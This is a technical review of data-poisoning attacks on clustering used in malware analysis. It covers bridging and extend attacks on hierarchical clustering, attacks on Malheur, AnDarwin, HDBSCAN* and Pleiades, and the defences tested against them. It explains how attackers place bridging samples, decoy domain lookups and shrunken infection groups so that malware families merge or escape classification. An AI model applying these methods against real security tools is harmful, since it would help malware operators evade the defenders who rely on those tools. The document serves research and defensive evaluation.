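### Perfect knowledge and free choice of features

The cutting rule understates the damage and the assumption of perfect knowledge overstates it, so the figures are neither the most nor the least damage to expect in the field. They do show that a few well-placed points can break up a single-linkage clustering of these data. An attacker working from a substitute collection would see somewhat different gaps, and a sample aimed at the wrong place might have no effect, as happened with the random points. The 2013 experiments did not test an attacker with substitute data.

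The attacker could also choose any feature values within the range of the data. This is realistic for digits, since any set of 784 pixel values is an image, but a malware attacker needs a program whose traffic produces the chosen numbers. Biggio and colleagues considered this a minor problem, because traffic features correspond directly to things a program can do, such as sending more requests or using longer addresses. That is plausible for six simple statistics, although some details would not work, such as midpoints that require half a request. However, the experiment added feature vectors rather than actual programs. In their later work on *Malheur*, Biggio and colleagues describe constructing real samples to match the desired vectors as the main difficulty.

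The experiment also simplified the malware system by testing only its coarse stage. Perdisci and colleagues' full system forms coarse clusters from traffic statistics, divides each into finer ones and then merges similar clusters. The later stages might have separated some wrongly merged families or rejoined some fragments. Biggio and colleagues also replaced BIRCH, the coarse-stage algorithm in the version they simplified, with single linkage, because Perdisci and colleagues had found that the change made little difference to cluster quality. That finding concerned ordinary data, and algorithms that perform equally well on such data may not be equally easy to poison.

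Finally, the scores don't reflect known malware families, so some of the splits may have separated samples that never belonged together. The digit simulation doesn't have this problem, because each starting cluster contained images of only one digit.

### Hiding 3s among the 6s

The 2013 paper also includes an obfuscation attack, which hides samples in a chosen cluster. Biggio and colleagues added 100 images of the digit 3 to the same 990 images, which gave four clusters. The attacker then moved every 3 towards its nearest 6, up to a maximum distance, aiming for three clusters: the 0s, the 1s, and the 6s together with the 3s.

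Here too the researchers cut the tree in the defender's favour, this time choosing the result closest to the four original clusters. With small changes, the 3s stayed apart from the 6s. As the permitted change grew, the cluster of 3s broke into two or three pieces, because a cut that isolated some of the 3s kept the rest from joining the 6s. At a maximum distance of about 3 to 4, the attack succeeded almost perfectly, leaving three clusters. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image, would alter each pixel by 0.11 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. An example in the paper still looks much like a 3.

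Beyond a distance of 4, the attack became less effective. The number of clusters rose back to four, and some of the altered 3s separated from the 6s again, although every 3 was now at least as close to its target as before. Biggio and colleagues attribute this to the loss of accidental bridges. At a distance of 3 to 4, some of the altered images happened to lie between the two clusters and connected the remaining 3s to the 6s. When the attacker moved these images further, they joined the cluster of 6s and left a gap between it and the remaining 3s.

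The same thing can happen with three points on a line. Suppose the cut-off distance is 1.5, the nearest 6 is at 0, and two altered 3s are at 1.2 and 2.4. Each point is 1.2 from the next, so all three belong to one cluster. If the first 3 moves to 0.4 and the second only to 2.2, they are 1.8 apart and the second is no longer in the cluster. With real images this can happen because each 3 moves towards its own nearest 6, in its own direction, and some reach their targets sooner than others.

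An attacker might therefore not need to alter every sample. A few well-placed 3s could form a bridge and bring the unaltered ones into the cluster of 6s. Biggio and colleagues suggested this strategy but left it for later work. It would make obfuscation harder to distinguish from poisoning, since the attacker would use a bridge to hide samples rather than cause general disorder. The researchers tested obfuscation only on digits, so the experiment does not show whether malware could be hidden this way.

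### The attack on complete linkage

A midpoint is a poor choice against complete linkage, which measures the distance between two clusters by their farthest members. *Poisoning Complete-Linkage Hierarchical Clustering* (Biggio, Rota Bulò and colleagues, 2014) introduced an attack that stretches clusters from the outside. The attacker finds the two samples in a cluster that are farthest apart and considers a new point beyond each of them, on the line through both. The step outwards is half the cluster's width or half the distance to the nearest sample of another cluster, whichever is smaller. With k clusters, this gives 2k candidates. Stretching a cluster can make the algorithm split it in two, and one of the pieces may then join a neighbouring cluster.

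Samples A, B, C and D lie at 0, 1.0, 2.1 and 3.3, and the cut-off distance is 1.5. Complete linkage groups them as {A, B} and {C, D}. The first cluster is 1.0 wide and C is 1.1 from B, so one candidate lies 0.5 beyond B, at 1.5. If the attacker adds it, the algorithm pairs it with B first. C is now 1.1 from the farther member of that pair and 1.2 from D, so it joins the pair instead of D. A is 2.1 from C and D is 2.3 from B, both beyond the cut-off, so A and D end up alone. The added sample has split both original clusters and put B and C together.

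The attack has three versions. In Extend (Best), the attacker reruns the clustering for every candidate. In Extend (Hard), the attacker assumes, without rerunning the clustering, that the half of the cluster nearest the new point will break away. The attacker also assumes that this half will join another cluster if one lies closer to the point than the width of the original cluster. Extend (Soft) replaces the firm assignments with probabilities, as Bridge (Soft) does.

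Biggio and colleagues used the same three kinds of data, the same limits on the attacker and the same cutting rule as in 2013. The table shows the most effective attack on each linkage rule.

| Data and share of poisoning samples | Single linkage (Split / Merge) | Complete linkage (Split / Merge) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial points, 20% | Bridge (Soft): 3.85 / 1.22 | Extend (Best): 2.15 / 2.05 |
| Malware, 5% | Bridge (Soft): 2.76 / 1.12 | Extend (Best): 1.83 / 1.36 |
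| Digits, 1% | Bridge (Hard): 34.0 / 1.02 | Extend (Soft): 1.60 / 1.07 |

On the artificial points, the researchers also tried a much more thorough grid search, which tested 2,500 positions for each added sample. Extend (Best) did almost as much damage starting with eight candidates. Random (Best) was only slightly behind, because the harmful positions covered large areas of the plane. On the malware, Random (Best) did slightly better than Extend (Soft), but Extend (Best) beat both. Careful placement thus helped the attacker less against complete linkage than against single linkage when there were few features. On the digits, random images again formed one extra cluster together and had no effect on the others.

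The versions without trial runs were also less reliable than their single-linkage counterparts. On the malware, Bridge (Soft) and Bridge (Hard) had done better than Bridge (Best), but Extend (Best) beat both Extend versions that skip the trial runs. Biggio and colleagues take this as a sign that complete linkage's response to a new point is harder to predict. An attacker without the full dataset could not carry out the trial runs exactly.

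At equal levels of poisoning, clusters broke into far fewer pieces under complete linkage than under single linkage. The difference is largest on the digits, where two added images split the single-linkage clusters into 100, while ten left complete linkage with only four or five. The experiments do not show how much poisoning it takes to do the same damage under each rule, because Split counts pieces without regard to their size. If 33 images drop out of a cluster of 330 one by one, Split is 34 and 10,329 pairs of images are separated. If the cluster breaks in half, Split is only 2 but 27,225 pairs are separated. Complete linkage tends to break clusters into larger pieces, so its lower Split scores exaggerate its advantage. It also had the higher Merge scores on the artificial points and the malware, even with a cutting rule that avoids mergers where possible.

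## The attack on Malheur with behaviour reports from real malware

In the simulations, the attacker could add any point within the range of the data, even one that no program could produce. In 2014, Biggio and colleagues tried the bridging attack on Malheur, using the recorded behaviour of real malware. They limited the attacker to changes that a working program could plausibly make. Konrad Rieck, who had led the work on Malheur, was one of the researchers.

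### From a feature vector back to a program

The attacker plans a bridge as a feature vector but has to submit a file. Malheur can compute a file's vector from its behaviour, but there is no general method for building a program that produces a desired vector. Researchers call this the problem of inverting the feature mapping.

Biggio and colleagues limited which vectors the attacker may choose. The attacker copies a malware sample from the data under attack and only adds features to the copy, so the program still does everything it did before.

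The copy keeps its original behaviour only so that it gets into the collection, because a simple antivirus check might discard a harmless file before clustering.

This rule still leaves the attacker much freedom in the configuration that Biggio and colleagues attacked. They set Malheur to level 1, which ignores the arguments of system calls, and to sequences of length one (q = 1), so each feature records only whether the program made a certain kind of system call at least once. The older of their two datasets contained 85 kinds of call and the newer one 78, so a report with thousands of entries shrinks to a set of at most 85 items. The attacker can add a feature by adding a call of a kind not yet in the report, in any position and with any arguments.

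The rule prevents the attacker from using the exact midpoint. The substitute is a copy of the smaller sample with some of the other's features added. Biggio and colleagues warn that this copy can lie farther from both samples than they lie from each other, but Malheur's distance formula rules this out if all the added features come from the other sample. Each addition brings the copy closer to the other sample, and even adding all of them takes it no farther from the original than the other sample is. The copy fails when it is still farther from its neighbours than the cut-off distance.

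Whether it fails depends on how many features each sample has, as well as the distance between them. In the earlier example, the two samples had 10 features each and were 1.0 apart, and their best bridge was 0.61 from both. A sample with 10 features and another with those 10 plus 30 more are also 1.0 apart, but their best bridge has 20 features and is 0.77 from both. At a cut-off distance of 0.63, one added sample can join the first pair but not the second. At that cut-off, no single sample built this way can join two reports if one has more than about 2.4 times as many features as the other. At 0.49, the limit is about 1.7 times. A program that does much more than another is therefore hard to bridge to it directly, even if their shared behaviour includes everything the smaller program does.

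### The data and the six attacks

The older dataset has 3,131 samples collected up to August 2009. Biggio and colleagues say it combines the set that Rieck and colleagues used to calibrate Malheur with seven daily collections. But Rieck and colleagues counted 3,133 reports in the calibration set alone and another 33,698 in the daily collections, so the attacked data were almost certainly just the calibration set, which covers 24 families, with two reports missing.

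The newer dataset has 657 samples from 2013. The researchers picked five of the ten most common detections in a threat report by the antivirus company Kaspersky, choosing those for which they could find between 100 and 150 samples.

| Kaspersky label | Samples |
|---|---|
| Trojan.Win32.Starter.lgb | 150 |
| Virus.Win32.Nimnul.a | 146 |
| DangerousObject.Multi.Generic | 129 |
| Trojan.Win32.Generic | 120 |
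| Virus.Win32.Sality.gen | 112 |

DangerousObject.Multi.Generic and Trojan.Win32.Generic look like catch-all labels, and files that share one need not share code or behaviour. This may partly explain why the clustering matched the labels poorly. The plotted F-measures for the newer data, with and without poisoning, all lie between 52% and 72%.

The researchers split each dataset at random into two halves. They used one half to find the cut-off distance with the highest F-measure, then clustered the other half, about 1,565 older samples or 329 newer ones, at that cut-off and attacked it. They added poisoning samples until these made up 20% of the total. They repeated this five times and averaged the results. The cut-off distance averaged 0.49 on the older data and 0.63 on the newer data and hardly varied between runs.

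The three bridging attacks, Bridge (Best), Bridge (Hard) and Bridge (Soft), are adapted to binary vectors. In Random and Random (Best), the attacker now adds a random number of features to copies of randomly chosen malware samples instead of placing random points.

The sixth attack, F-measure (Best), works like Bridge (Best), except that the attacker picks the candidate that lowers the F-measure most. This requires the family labels, which a real attacker may not have. It was included to show how much an attacker loses by not having them.

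### Forty clusters become one

On the older data, Bridge (Best) reduced 40 clusters to five when poisoning samples made up 2% of the total. At 5%, all samples were in one cluster. Biggio and colleagues say in their introduction that 3% can completely subvert the clustering.

Exactly 2% of the total would be 32 added samples, but the marks on Biggio and colleagues' charts fit steps of 39, so "2%" could also mean 39.

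| Share of poisoning samples | Samples added | Clusters left |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 40 |
| 2% | 32 to 39 | 5 |
| 5% | 78 to 82 | 1 |

The attacker needed about one sample for each of the 35 mergers that reduced 40 clusters to five. The remaining four mergers took up to 50 more samples, or up to about 12 per merger on average. By then the attacker had probably bridged the narrow gaps between clusters and had to build chains of samples across the wide ones.

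Some of the early mergers may have done no harm. The clean clustering had 40 clusters for 24 families, so at least 16 clusters were surplus, and joining two fragments of one family improves the result. The later mergers must have done harm, because five clusters cannot represent 24 families. Even if each cluster consisted mainly of a different one of the five largest families and no family was split, precision would be at most 0.44 and the F-measure at most 0.61. With a single cluster, the F-measure is about 0.17.

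Bridge (Soft) and Bridge (Hard) needed slightly more samples for similar results. Random did not change the F-measure or the grouping of the original samples, because each random sample formed its own cluster. Random (Best) did slightly better, only because the attacker had more tries.

F-measure (Best) did about as much damage as Bridge (Best), so an attacker loses little by not knowing the families. Biggio and colleagues argue from this that their objective should also work against systems other than Malheur. The result is weak evidence for that, because both attacks choose from the same list of candidates, which comes from the structure of single linkage. They would probably perform similarly whatever score the attacker used to rank the list.

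The percentages also depend on the size of the dataset. If each merger takes about one sample, the number of samples an attacker needs depends on the number of clusters. Rieck and colleagues found 434 clusters in their week of 33,698 reports, so joining them all at that rate would take 433 samples, or 1.3% of the total. This figure is only illustrative, because those clusters came from a different configuration and may have been farther apart.

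### Which cut-off distance was used

Bridging samples mostly broke clusters apart in Biggio and colleagues' 2013 simulations, but merged them on Malheur. The difference is probably due to how the researchers chose the cut-off distance.

The 2014 paper describes two different rules for where to cut the tree. The theory section repeats the 2013 rule, which cuts the tree after each attack wherever the result is closest to the clean clustering. The experiment section describes the cut-off as calibrated on the other half of the data and fixed throughout the attack.

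Only the fixed cut-off is consistent with the results. If the clean clusters had matched the 24 families, putting all the samples in one cluster would change about 94% of pairs, while leaving every sample on its own would change only about 6%. The 2013 rule would therefore have cut the tree low and produced hundreds of tiny clusters rather than a single large one.

With a fixed cut-off, adding a sample can merge single-linkage clusters but cannot split them, because it can create new paths of short links and leaves the existing ones in place. Recall therefore cannot fall, so the attack reduces the F-measure only by lowering precision.

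The fixed cut-off is not the worst case for the attacker, because it describes an analyst who calibrates the tool once and leaves it alone. Biggio and colleagues say that their rule is the worst case, so the attack might do even more damage under another rule, but that is true only of the 2013 rule. An analyst who noticed that 40 clusters had become five might recover some of the families by lowering the cut-off distance, but break up others. The study did not test how much lowering the cut-off would help.

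The reported average distance between samples is also hard to reconcile with the cut-off of 0.49. The researchers give the average over all pairs as about 0.2 and use it as the smoothing value h for Bridge (Soft). But at that cut-off, any two samples in different clusters are more than 0.49 apart, so if about 94% of pairs were in different clusters, the average would be at least 0.46. The two figures are probably on different scales. If the cut-off is the one on a different scale, the calculations above of which samples can be bridged would change, but the reported numbers of clusters would not.

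### The attack on the newer malware

On the newer data, the bridging attacks merged some clusters, but then further poisoning had no effect. Every remaining candidate was too far from its neighbours, so each new sample formed a cluster of its own.

The attack had already done a lot of damage by then. For Bridge (Best), the objective d_c reached 250, which Biggio and colleagues explain as 250 pairs of samples changing their assignment. But by their formula, as noted earlier, a value of 250 means 31,250 changed pairs, about 58% of the 53,956 pairs that the 329 samples form.

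With a fixed cut-off, clusters can only merge, so the two samples in each of these pairs must have ended up in the same cluster. This requires one cluster to hold at least 58% of the samples, or about 190 of the 329. No label accounts for more than about 23% of the data, so this cluster must have mixed samples with at least three different labels. For comparison, merging everything would have changed about 80% of pairs if the clean clusters had matched the labels. The attack was less effective on the newer data than on the older data, but an analyst would still have found most of the malware in one group.

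Biggio and colleagues suggest that the attack stalled because the newer data had fewer features, which left the attacker fewer ways to build a bridge. But it had only slightly fewer, 78 instead of 85, and other differences between the datasets could matter more. The newer dataset had about a fifth as many samples, and with fewer samples in the same space, the closest pairs between clusters tend to be farther apart. It also contained different malware families, some of which may have made far more kinds of system call than others, which would make a single bridge less likely to work.

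The larger cut-off distance should have helped the attacker. At 0.63, one added sample can join two samples of equal size that share only about 45% of their features, whereas at 0.49 they must share about 71%. The clusters that remained must have been too far apart for one sample to join. A chain of several samples might still have joined them, but the attacker adds samples one at a time, and the first samples in a chain usually bring no immediate gain.

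### Malheur with its prototypes switched off

Biggio and colleagues attacked a simplified Malheur. Rieck and colleagues recommend comparing pairs of consecutive calls (q = 2) with some of their arguments, and clustering prototypes with complete linkage. Biggio and colleagues used single calls without arguments, and single linkage without prototypes. They left prototypes to later work because, they say, prototypes act as a kind of complete-linkage step before the clustering, so the attack would need substantial changes.

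Nobody has tested whether prototypes would stop the attack, but the way they work suggests they could both hinder and help it. A bridging sample that lies close enough to an existing prototype joins that prototype's group and plays no part in the clustering. It can affect the clustering only if it is far enough from the other reports to become a prototype itself.

A poisoning sample that becomes a prototype could have more influence than it would if the algorithm clustered every report directly. In Rieck and colleagues' tests at level 1, about 91 prototypes represented all 3,133 reports. If 39 poisoning samples became prototypes alongside those 91, they would be 30% of the points the algorithm clusters but only about 1% of the reports. The selection procedure also favours unusual samples, and a prototype supplied by the attacker could determine a genuine report's cluster.

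Complete linkage on the prototypes should make simple bridges much less effective. The attack on complete linkage described in the previous section might work instead, but Biggio and colleagues tested it on traffic statistics and images, not on Malheur's binary vectors.

Running Malheur on daily batches of reports may offer more protection than either of these steps, because it never re-clusters groups from earlier batches. A bridging sample submitted on Tuesday therefore cannot merge two clusters formed on Monday. The attacker can only interfere with families new to the current batch or add samples to an existing cluster.

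The same procedure helps a patient attacker, because Malheur adds the reports it holds in reserve to the next batch. An isolated poisoning sample would normally be held in reserve, so an attacker could submit a chain over several days and the early samples would still be there when the last one arrived. The 2014 experiment attacked a single batch and tested neither possibility.

The attacker again had perfect knowledge, including the exact samples in the half under attack and the cut-off distance. A real attacker could learn Malheur's features from its public code, but is much less likely to know which other files an analyst will cluster. Biggio and colleagues again did not test an attacker with only substitute data, who would probably need more samples per merger.

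### Would other features help?

Biggio and colleagues don't expect a more detailed configuration to stop a skilled attacker. They cite earlier research on intrusion detection in which attackers produced artificial sequences of system calls, and point out that a malware author fully controls what the program does. But that research was mainly about escaping detection. A bridge has to be within a certain distance of two particular samples, which may be a stricter requirement.

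Longer sequences make it harder to add one feature without adding others. Take the toy report "a b a b", which contains the pairs ab and ba. An attacker who wants to add only the pair cd can put c and d at the end, but this also creates the pair bc. Inserting the calls in the middle creates two unwanted pairs and, if the interrupted pair occurs only once in the report, also removes a feature. Adding a set of pairs from another sample would therefore usually add others that neither sample has, moving the candidate away from both. Copying a long stretch of the other program's calls would limit the problem, since the unwanted pairs occur only where the stretch begins and ends.

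Rieck and colleagues preferred to include arguments because they make the tool harder to evade. A program that imitates another family has to use valid arguments, such as the right directories, and so do some of the harmful things that family does. This may deter someone trying to disguise a program, but it matters less for poisoning, because the attacker is submitting malware anyway and doesn't mind what it does in an analyst's sandbox.

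Biggio and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the clustering algorithm, so changing the features can hardly fix it. Yet in discussing the newer data, they suggest that having fewer features may have hampered the attack, and that restricting the features could make clustering more robust. The two statements are compatible if "fix" means removing the weakness altogether. Single linkage will join clusters through a chain of close samples whatever the features are, but the features determine how long that chain must be and whether any working program can produce the samples needed for it.

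The experiment doesn't show how much protection this could offer. A direct test would remove some of the 85 features from the older dataset and repeat the attack, keeping the families and the number of samples the same. It would also need to measure the clustering's accuracy without the attack, because removing features may make different families look alike, and the loss of accuracy could offset the gain in robustness.

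### Replications and newer tools

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the Malheur experiment or a bridging attack on a newer tool for clustering malware by behaviour. The paper by Biggio and colleagues did not go unnoticed, since it had 108 citations in Scopus by mid-2026. They predicted in 2014 that others could adapt the attack to several other malware clustering systems with minor modifications, but this remains untested.

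The closest later work uses other data or attacks other kinds of system. In 2026, Villani and colleagues, whose team included two researchers from the 2014 study, still described attacks on clustering as little explored. They mentioned malware as an application but ran their experiments on images and newsgroup posts. They also listed several earlier attacks on clustering algorithms, but none repeated the experiment on malware behaviour.

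Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, poisoned a malware classifier by adding altered malware files with false labels to its training data. When these files made up 0.5% of the data labelled by family, the share of adversarial files that evaded the retrained classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. This is further evidence that a small share of bad data can seriously damage malware analysis. It doesn't support the bridging attack in particular, because the damage came from false labels, which clustering algorithms don't use.

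Hiding malware in a chosen behavioural cluster is also untested. Biggio and colleagues say some clusters may describe legitimate software, which would give an attacker a reason to imitate it. They call carrying out such an attack with realistic features an open problem.

A replication would not be difficult to set up. Rieck and colleagues' data have been public since 2009, and *Malheur* is open source, with its code last changed in May 2019. The most useful version would switch the prototypes and complete linkage back on and give the attacker only a substitute dataset.

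## Attacks on density-based, graph-based, centroid and neural clustering

Much recent malware clustering uses k-means, density-based methods or graphs instead of single linkage, so the bridging attack would matter less if those methods resisted it. Researchers have been attacking these methods since 2015, but mostly on datasets of images, text and Android apps. Only one of the studies below, on a detection system called Pleiades, used traffic from real malware.

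The studies also differ in what the attacker can do. In some, including the Malheur experiment, the attacker adds new samples. In others, the attacker alters samples already in the data, which assumes that some of those samples belong to the attacker.

### Bridges between clusters of Android apps

AnDarwin finds plagiarised Android apps, which thieves republish to collect the advertising income. Its builders ran it on 265,000 apps from 17 app markets. The tool reads an app's code without running it and represents the app as a set of features, each standing for a group of near-identical functions. The similarity of two apps is the number of features they share divided by the number that at least one of them has. AnDarwin uses a form of DBSCAN to cluster apps whose similarity reaches a threshold. If a cluster contains apps from several authors, some of those apps are probably plagiarised.

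In 2015, Crussell and Kegelmeyer attacked AnDarwin, a tool Crussell had helped build, by adding samples. The attacker knows every app's features and the resulting clusters, chooses two clusters, fills the gap between them with a chain of new apps, and then repeats this with another pair. They call this a confidence attack because the aim is to make analysts lose faith in the tool. The analysts might abandon it or waste time investigating false alarms.

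Suppose the similarity threshold is 0.5, and two apps have 30 features each and none in common. The attacker adds one app with 20 features from the first and 10 from the second, and another with 10 from the first and 20 from the second. Each app in the chain now shares 20 features with the next, out of 40 distinct features between them, which gives a similarity of 0.5. Two added apps are therefore enough to connect the original pair. At a threshold of 0.8, the attacker would need eight.

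These bridging samples both add and remove features, whereas the rules of the Malheur experiment did not allow removal. Crussell and Kegelmeyer argue that such apps are feasible because an app can contain code that never runs but that AnDarwin still counts. Adding such code does not work against behavioural clustering, because a behaviour report records only what a program does in the sandbox.

The chain also has to be dense enough to meet DBSCAN's minimum number of neighbours. Crussell and Kegelmeyer, in *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit, Supplementary Material*, calculate how many apps the attacker must add. At a threshold of 0.5, two are enough if the minimum, which counts the point itself, is three or less. A minimum of five takes five added apps, and a minimum of nine takes eleven. The attacker may also have to add more apps, up to twice the minimum, to turn the two ends of the chain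 into core points.

An attacker can join a small app to a large one by first adding a few apps of increasing size. At a threshold of 0.5, each can be twice as large as the one before, so a tenfold difference in size takes only three or four more samples. On Malheur, a difference in size could defeat a single bridging sample, but this calculation suggests that an attacker could get around that with a chain of samples.

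Crussell and Kegelmeyer tested the attack on 273 randomly chosen clusters, which held 1,394 apps. Even a small number of mergers greatly reduced the accuracy of plagiarism detection. They followed the damage up to about 1,200 added samples, or nearly half of the resulting data, far more than the 5% that merged everything in the Malheur experiment. The share was larger partly because each bridge joined only two clusters and never a third by accident. Unrelated apps share few features, so the space between clusters is mostly empty. They suggest that in a more crowded feature space, accidental mergers could reduce the number of samples the attack needs.

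An analyst could raise the similarity threshold or the minimum number of neighbours, but AnDarwin would then miss some plagiarised apps. Crussell and Kegelmeyer instead trained a classifier to recognise the added samples from measures of how abnormal each sample is. The defender simulates an attack on one part of the data, trains the classifier on the result, and uses it to clean the other part. Training on as few as five simulated mergers allowed a nearly complete recovery, as long as the defender assumed less tampering than had occurred.

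The recovery was less stable when the attacker started with the clusters that held the most original apps and made many mergers. A more serious limitation is that the simulated attack always chose its clusters by the same rule as the real attack. Defenders are unlikely to know that rule, and Crussell and Kegelmeyer left testing mismatched rules to future work.

*Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a doctoral thesis from Purdue University, describes a similar trade-off for defenders. Monitoring the data for gradual shifts can reveal an ongoing attack, but it also makes the detector worse at its normal work. The thesis studies DBSCAN for detecting unusual records rather than finding families, and estimates how many poisoning samples an attacker needs.

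### Genetic attacks that alter existing samples

In *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* (2022), Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo give the attacker control of a few samples already in the data. The attacker does not need to know the clustering algorithm or its settings, but must be able to run it repeatedly on the whole dataset. The attacker uses a genetic search to look for small changes to these samples that disturb the clustering as much as possible.

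Villani and colleagues use the same kind of search in their 2026 attack, Sonic, against HDBSCAN\*. It runs for 110 rounds:

1. Apply a set of changes to the controlled samples and cluster the data.
2. Score the changes by how different the clustering has become, with a penalty for every feature altered.
3. Choose an earlier set of changes, favouring those with good scores, and mix it with the current one.
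4. Move some of the altered samples towards the nearest sample in another cluster, and cancel some changes at random.

To save time, Sonic searches with FISHDBC, an approximate version of HDBSCAN\* that can add points to an existing clustering. The attacker clusters the untouched samples once, saves the result, and inserts only the altered samples in each round. After the search, the attacker uses the best changes against HDBSCAN\*.

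Villani and colleagues measure damage with adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is 1 when the clusterings before and after the attack are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. They count every noise point as a separate cluster. Otherwise, two samples that both became noise would still appear to share a cluster. The rule also lets an attack achieve a low AMI just by turning samples into noise, without merging any clusters.

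The Sonic experiments used three sets of images and one of newsgroup posts, with no malware. Each image problem had two clusters of 2,000 typical images, such as handwritten 0s and 4s, and the text problem had about 2,300 posts on four topics. Sonic did about as much damage as the search by Cinà and colleagues, in far less time. When the attacker controlled 1% of the samples, Sonic was 27 times faster on the digits and 84 times faster on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. At 10%, it was only 8 to 10 times faster on the digits and 22 times faster on CIFAR-10, because more altered samples need updating in each round. On artificial data with fewer than about 200 features or 500 samples, Sonic saved little or no time.

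Villani and colleagues then tested the altered samples on algorithms that the search had not targeted. The table gives the AMI after an attack prepared with the stand-in for HDBSCAN\*. Each percentage is the share of samples altered, and the number after it is the most that any feature could change.

| Algorithm attacked | Digits, 1%, 0.2 | Digits, 10%, 0.5 | Newsgroups, 5%, 0.2 | Newsgroups, 10%, 0.5 |
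|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN\* | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| DBSCAN\* | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Single linkage | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average linkage | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Complete linkage | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Ward's linkage | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

Both sets of results in the paper are labelled "20 Newsgroups", although according to the text one of them is for the digits. The set with scores near 0 is probably the digits, because merging the only two clusters brings the AMI to 0. Merging two of four equal clusters would leave it at about 0.75.

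Altering 40 of the digit images (1%) almost destroyed the clusters under single linkage and both density-based methods. The same images had practically no effect on average, complete or Ward's linkage. (Ward's linkage merges the two clusters whose merger least increases the spread within clusters.) On the newsgroups, HDBSCAN\* resisted the attack better than single linkage but far less well than Ward's linkage.

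Part of this resistance arises because the attack was aimed at another algorithm. Villani and colleagues report how much each score differs from that of a direct attack with the slower search. For Ward's linkage on the newsgroups with the larger budget, the difference is 0.35, so a direct attack would leave its AMI at about 0.58 instead of 0.93. On the digits with the 1% budget, the differences for the three resistant methods are at most 0.03, so a direct attack would still leave their AMI at 0.96 or above. Their advantage under small budgets therefore looks real, at least for two well-separated clusters of images.

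The attacker had the complete dataset in all of these tests, so they do not show what happens when the attacker has to guess the other samples. Not knowing the algorithm was a minor obstacle, because changes prepared for one density-based method often worked on another.

### Decoy names and the Pleiades system

Malware needs to find its operator's server, and defenders can block any fixed address it carries. Some malware avoids such blocking with a domain generation algorithm, which produces a long list of new domain names every day. The operator registers only a few of them, so most of the infected machine's lookups fail.

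Pleiades, a commercially deployed system, detects such malware from the failed lookups, on the assumption that machines with the same infection look up the same names. Its records of which machine looked up which name form a graph linking machines to names. It groups the names by spectral clustering, which compresses these records with singular value decomposition (SVD) to keep only the strongest patterns, then clusters names with similar compressed records. A classifier then uses the spelling of the names in each cluster to match it to a known malware family or report a new one. Pleiades clusters names rather than malware files, but lookups are behaviour, so it is the closest of the systems here to behavioural malware clustering.

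In *Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering* (2017), Chen, Nadji and colleagues tested two attacks on a simplified copy of the system. Four of the seven researchers had worked on the original. Their data came from 12 days of traffic at a US telecommunications company, averaging 262,000 machines and 1.8 million failed names a day. Before the attacks, the classifier mislabelled only one of 267 clusters from four malware families.

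They compared attackers with three levels of knowledge. The weakest knows only what its own infected machines do, plus public information. The next has a day of traffic from a university network with 8,782 machines, and the strongest has the telecommunications company's data. All three know the algorithm and its settings, and can test clusters on the classifier or a good copy of it, so even the weakest attacker lacks only other people's data.

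This lack matters more for Pleiades than for Malheur, because a domain name's position after the compression depends on every lookup in the network. In Malheur, a file's feature vector depends only on that file, so an attacker can compute it without any other data.

The first attack is noise injection. For every name the malware looks up, the infected machine also looks up a decoy that resembles a harmless name. Because the same machines look up both names, the two have identical records, and a method that relies on those records cannot tell them apart. Half the names in the cluster are then decoys, or two thirds if the attacker uses two for each name.

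A decoy, unlike a bridging sample, can work without joining two existing clusters. The malware's names still end up together, but the mixture of spellings no longer resembles any known family, so the classifier fails. The weakest attacker reduced the classifier's estimate for the correct family to zero in 84% of the resulting clusters with one decoy per name, and in 87% with two. The classifier mislabelled every cluster for every attacker, so the stronger attackers gained little from their extra data.

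Chen and colleagues also tried two other ways of clustering the graph. Community discovery looks for groups of machines and names with many links among them. Node2vec takes random walks through the graph and places names close together if they tend to appear in the same walks. The attack reduced the share of correctly labelled clusters from 80% to 2% for community discovery, and from 89% to 0.8% for node2vec.

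The extra lookups would tell little to a defender watching for machines with many failed lookups, because most infected machines already stood out. About 91% of them had looked up more failed names than 95% of the machines on the network, and adding one decoy per name moved their average rank only from the 99.74th percentile to the 99.85th. The remaining 9% moved from about the 70th percentile to the 89th.

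As a defence, Chen and colleagues retrained the classifier on clusters that contained decoys, which raised the share of correct labels to 98% for both community discovery and node2vec. They report that only 0.2% of clusters remain too noisy to use after the defences. The retrained classifier also handled twice as many decoys fairly well, mislabelling 7.3% of clusters on average. But it produced more false positives in most cases. For the Pykspa family, the false positive rate rose from 0.32% to 1.64%.

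The repair also leaves the decoys in the clusters. It trains the classifier to recognise a family despite one kind of contamination, so an attacker could try again with a new style of decoy. A program that derived a signature directly from the cluster would still be using a list that was half decoys.

### Groups too small for Pleiades to notice

In the second attack, the attacker makes a group of infected machines look smaller than it is by having them look up fewer names, or by having fewer of them look up each name. The group then contributes so little to the overall pattern that the compression discards it. Its names end up in a catch-all cluster of tens of thousands of unrelated names, or in small mixed clusters that the classifier can't identify.

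Chen and colleagues tested the attack on a group of ten machines infected with Suppobox malware, which together looked up 618 domain names. They tried different combinations of how many names to keep and how many machines looked up each one. When the compression was set to keep 35 patterns, the number given by a standard rule, about 75% of the combinations worked.

The weakest attacker cannot check the result and has to pick a combination at random, so the 75% evasion rate depends on which combinations count as possible. Many of the successful combinations would leave the malware with few names or few machines per name, which a real operator might not accept.

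An attacker who knew the limit would have to give up very little. Keeping 380 of the 618 names was enough, even if all ten machines looked up every one of them. The machines then made 61% of the possible lookups across the original 618 names, up from 48%, so the malware was better connected.

Keeping more patterns forces the attacker to give up more names in order to hide. With 80 patterns, the attacker could keep only 160 names, and with 200 only 60. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the number of patterns by running the attack against one's own system. In this case, that gave 200 patterns and cut the success rate to 25%. With 300 patterns, the success rate hardly changed, and the malware could hide while keeping more of its lookups than it could with 200.

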